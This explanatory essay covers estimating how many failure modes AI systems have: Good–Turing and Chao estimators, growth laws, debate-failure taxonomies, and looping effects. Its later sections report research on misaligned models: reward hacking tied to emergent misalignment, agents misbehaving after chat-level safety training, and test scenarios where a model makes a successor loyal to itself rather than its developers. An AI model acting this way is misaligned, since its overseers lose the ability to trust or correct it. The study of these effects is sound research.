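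The species that ecologists have caught only once help them estimate how many they have never caught. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that came out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. It estimates the chance that the next case will belong to a new category as f₁/n, where n is the number of cases and f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once. The reason is that if we remove one case from the sample at random, its category is missing from the rest only if it was the sole example, and the chance of picking such a case is f₁/n.

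Suppose an engineer sorts 100 failures into 12 categories, four of which contain one failure and two of which contain two. The next failure has a 4% chance of belonging to a new category. A formula from the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen categories as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of categories seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here that is 16/4 = 4, for a total of 16 categories. This is a minimum, because any number of categories could be too rare to show up in 100 failures.

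*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which counts the different meanings among a model's answers, describes another way to estimate the total. It divides the number of known categories by the share of cases they cover, 1 − f₁/n. With 12 known categories and a share of 0.96, the result is only 12.5, because the calculation assumes unseen categories are about as common as known ones.

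Forecasts far beyond the sample are unreliable. The classical formula in *UCS* (2026) predicts the number of new categories in a further sample t times as large as tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ and so on, where f₁ is the number of categories seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and f₃ the number seen three times. With a sample of 100 failures and a forecast for 500 more, t is 5, so each category seen twice subtracts 25 from the forecast and each category seen three times adds 125. One more example of a category already seen twice can raise the forecast by 150. Researchers use smoothed versions of the formula to reduce these swings.

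The estimates also depend on how finely the items are grouped. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good–Turing and Chao methods to items sampled from language models. With coarse groups, it estimates about 191 in total for one task and 550 for another. Even these estimates may be too high, because the groups depend on wording, and paraphrases counted as separate items raise the number of items seen only once. Similarly, an engineer who splits "invented source" into court cases, journal articles and books will probably have more categories with only one failure, and will conclude that more categories are missing.

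### The argument that no set of remedies is complete

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that nobody can finish the list of failure modes for AI use in general, but that engineers can come close for one deployment. They count two failures as the same mode if the same remedies bring both below a chosen error rate.

If a domain produces an endless series of failures, and each one escapes every finite set of remedies that covers all the earlier ones, then the domain has infinitely many failure modes and no finite set of remedies can cover them all. If it had a finite number of modes, say 50, then once all 50 had appeared, the next failure would belong to one of them. Any remedies that covered the earlier failures would cover that one too, which contradicts the assumption that it escapes them.

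The argument depends almost entirely on this supposition, which is too strong if read literally. If one remedy fixes invented sources and another fixes arithmetic errors, a set containing both remedies fixes both failures, so arithmetic errors do not escape every set that covers invented sources. The argument could use a weaker supposition, that some failure will escape whatever finite set of remedies engineers have assembled, but this is just the conclusion. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves call the result definitional and say it doesn't prove that every open-ended domain has infinitely many failure modes.

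An infinite list might not matter much in practice either. If the most common mode caused half of all failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, fixing the first ten would leave less than 0.1% of the failures. Arbuzov and colleagues accept this, and present their result as a limit on guarantees that cover every mode, not on average reliability.

### How fast the list grows in one deployment

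A deployment, in their sense, fixes the tasks, the formats, the users, the sources of knowledge, the standard for judging answers, the policies, the length of the workflow and the period of time. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is one deployment, and reviewing contracts from several is another. Within a deployment, they propose that after T failures

modes found ≤ A + σ ln T,

up to a ceiling that the deployment sets. Here ln is the natural logarithm, A is a constant and σ sets the rate of growth. Multiplying the number of failures by a given factor always raises the maximum by the same number of modes. With σ at 1.85, the value they recommend for planning, five further modes require e^(5/1.85), or about 15, times as many failures, and ten require about 220 times as many. Since the formula gives only a maximum, these multiples apply only if real discoveries stay close to it.

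The main alternative to logarithmic growth is Heaps' law, which describes how the vocabulary of a text grows with its length. Under this law the number of categories is K × T^b, where b is between 0 and 1 and is usually 0.4 to 0.6 for words. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that if failure modes were distributed between common and rare in the same way as words, their number would follow Heaps' law rather than grow logarithmically. They therefore offer logarithmic growth as an assumption for others to test. From existing taxonomies they infer that b is roughly 0.24 to 0.32 for failure modes.

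The choice of law makes a large difference. Each row below assumes that researchers found 17 categories in their first 10,000 failures.

| Growth law | Failures needed for 22 categories | Failures needed for 27 | Categories after 1 million failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, σ = 1.85 | 150,000 | 2.2 million | 26 |
| Heaps, b = 0.308 | 23,000 | 45,000 | 70 |
| Heaps, b = 0.5 | 17,000 | 25,000 | 170 |

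We can't tell which row is right from a single count, and Arbuzov and colleagues had only single counts. They took taxonomies with about 8 to 20 categories, drawn from roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures, and divided the number of categories by the logarithm of the number of failures. For ErrorAtlas this gives 17/ln 10,000 = 1.85. They acknowledge that these counts are endpoints rather than discovery curves, and that σ is a planning value, not a fitted law.

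The counts may also reflect what taxonomists find convenient. ErrorAtlas had a default cap of 25 categories, and someone summarising 300,000 errors still wants a readable table. If taxonomists tend to stop at about a dozen categories whatever the sample size, their lists will seem to grow very slowly.

Broad labels can make failures look more repetitive than they are. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of HumanEval in which two error types, AssertionError and NameError, covered 86% of the failures. But AssertionError alone accounted for 64%, and in this kind of test it usually means only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer. A program that sorts a list backwards and one that miscounts leap years would both get this label.

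Longer lists fit the formula badly. If A is zero, as in the calibration, then by the formula it would take more than a quadrillion failures to produce the 65 types that Li, Bahsoon and Chen collected. Both their list and ErrorAtlas, with its 35 datasets, cover many deployments, so breadth alone doesn't seem to explain the poor fit.

A few remedies might prevent many failures even if the list of failure modes is long. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the m most common of C failure modes cause a fraction ln m / ln C of all failures, so the top five of 17 modes would cause about 57%. If each remedy fixes one mode, five remedies would at least halve the error rate for individual decisions, and 13 would cut it by 90%. A user who needs every step of a long document to be right would need remedies for almost every mode on the list.

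### A discovery curve for failed debates

Arbuzov and colleagues knew of no published discovery curve for language model failures when they wrote. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) have since plotted one in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 discussions in which groups of agents discussed a question over several rounds and ended with a wrong answer. They then counted how many of the taxonomy's 26 detailed labels appeared in random samples of these discussions.

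| Discussions sampled | 50 | 200 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 26 labels found | 80.8% | 91.9% | 95.4% | 99.2% | 100% |

The curve had to level off because Pitre and colleagues had already made the list from all 3,211 discussions. The curve shows how much data someone would need to find the same labels again. To learn whether the list is complete, they would have to build a new taxonomy from each sample, or look for new labels in discussions they had not used.

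Good's method doesn't solve the problem. The researchers assigned labels 15,087 times, and only one label, sycophancy, appeared just once. The method's estimate of the chance that the next assignment needs a new label would be about one in 15,000. But the researchers had used a language model to consolidate the labels and told it not to keep "tiny one-off labels". That instruction is sensible for a readable taxonomy, but it removes the rare categories that the estimate depends on.

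In a separate check, annotators described what went wrong in 200 of the discussions without seeing the taxonomy, and 6.6% of the errors they identified matched none of its detailed labels. This is about a thousand times the Good–Turing figure. Some of these errors may be one-off mistakes rather than new failure modes, but the list clearly omits errors that people notice.

The definitions also affect which failures look rare. Sycophancy occurred in one discussion and "premature consensus" in 1,913, although both include agreeing with a majority without checking whether it is right. Sycophancy could have been one of the most common failures if the researchers had divided the two categories differently.

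Their rule for subdivision can also make the list grow. They divided any category with more than 600 distinct entries, which produced 11 finer labels within three of the 26 categories. A larger collection could push more categories over the threshold, so the taxonomy might gain labels even if agents failed in no new ways.

### New technology and longer lists

All these estimates assume that researchers keep sampling from the same population of failures. Arbuzov and colleagues include a time period in their definition of a deployment because a new tool or a new source of documents can introduce new failures. A list that is complete for one year's coding agent could therefore miss failures in the next year's.

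Sidhu and colleagues raise this problem for taxonomies based on technical methods. In a taxonomy made before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". They give this as an illustration and did not measure the share. Regular revision would keep the categories meaningful but make it hard to compare one year with another, as happened when strokes moved to a different chapter of the ICD.

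The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers extract from published frameworks, has grown with every version. Its *Repository Update* (2025) gives approximate figures.

| Version | Frameworks added | Risk categories added | Categories per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

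*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026. The last column shows no sign of discovery slowing. But the repository records what each framework lists, so two frameworks that describe the same risk in different words can add two entries. It also covers risks such as weapons development, where the AI system may be working as its user intends.

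The repository's classification grew only from 23 subdomains in 2024 to 24 at the end of 2025, while the number of entries more than doubled. So whether the list is nearly finished or growing fast depends on whether we count subdomains or entries. Individual frameworks still omit many subdomains. *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024) reports that the average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%.

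### Descriptions that change what they describe

A list could also stay incomplete because publishing it changes the failures. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifications of people can have *looping effects*, in which the classification changes the people and is then revised to fit them. Quarks, by contrast, behave the same whatever physicists call them. One of Hacking's examples was multiple personality. In the early 1970s patients with this diagnosis typically had two or three personalities. As the condition became well known, patients learned how someone with it was expected to behave, and within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then changed their description to fit the new patients.

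Hacking distinguished looping from cases where people merely act on what they have classified. Treating an infection with antibiotics may produce resistant bacteria, but the bacteria are not reacting to how they are classified. Training a model against a named failure looks more like the antibiotic case. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave safely in ordinary chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. After such training, developers may need a narrower category for the misbehavior that remains.

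Unlike bacteria, language models learn from text, including text about AI failures. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that training on documents that broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated emergent misalignment. This matters for Boyd's theory because cheating on tests and misbehaving elsewhere form the sort of property cluster a realist looks for, and what the model had read about cheating helped hold that cluster together.

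In the essay *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner proposed that models might misbehave because their training text describes AI systems misbehaving, and he called for experiments. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported the first controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

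They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers or loyal to itself. The invented documents described situations like those in the questions based on articles, but none matched the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
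|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of choosing the misaligned action by six points, to 51%, on the questions they matched, and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the result may show no preference rather than a preference for misbehaving. After further training to make all the models safe and helpful, the one trained on these documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

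The benefit of good examples lasted longer. After the same further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for the model with aligned examples and 34% for the model with ordinary text. But the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting as an agent. Aligned examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

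OpenAI later ran its own test in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* In an announcement quoted in *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, the researchers reported that reinforcement learning quickly erased what the models had learned from documents about aligned AI, and that the effect did not carry over when the models worked as agents. They added that expectations of misaligned AI fade too.

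AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that adding one more story about bad AI to the thousands that exist makes almost no difference, and that companies could filter such stories out if they proved harmful. Tice and colleagues' experiment supports the point about single stories, since adding an average of 2,780 documents about misaligned AI for each matched question had only a small effect. It doesn't show that the existing stories are harmless in total. The model trained with most discussion of AI removed misbehaved less, although its training data also contained less about how AI systems are supposed to behave.

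A model's description of itself may have a stronger effect. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers collected self-descriptions from a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When they trained the original GPT-4.1 on these descriptions, it became misaligned slightly more often than the model that had written them. Descriptions from the original model did not have a similar effect. But the paper notes that models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated text, so the content of the descriptions may not explain the result. Having another model paraphrase them would help separate the two explanations.

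This can happen without a model knowing that anyone has classified it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* suggests role-play as one mechanism. If a prompt resembles a story about a scheming AI, the model may continue the story. This effect is weaker than the one Hacking described, because the patients he wrote about knew their diagnosis, but it could still make a published description of a failure partly true.

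The loop would be complete only if researchers also revised their categories to fit the changed models and later models learned from the revised lists. Researchers could test whether descriptions of failures affect models by training two copies of a model on different descriptions of the same failures. One set of documents would describe sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as a single failure, and the other would describe them as unrelated. If the two behaviours rose and fell together more in the first copy, the number of failure modes in a model would depend partly on the lists people had already published.
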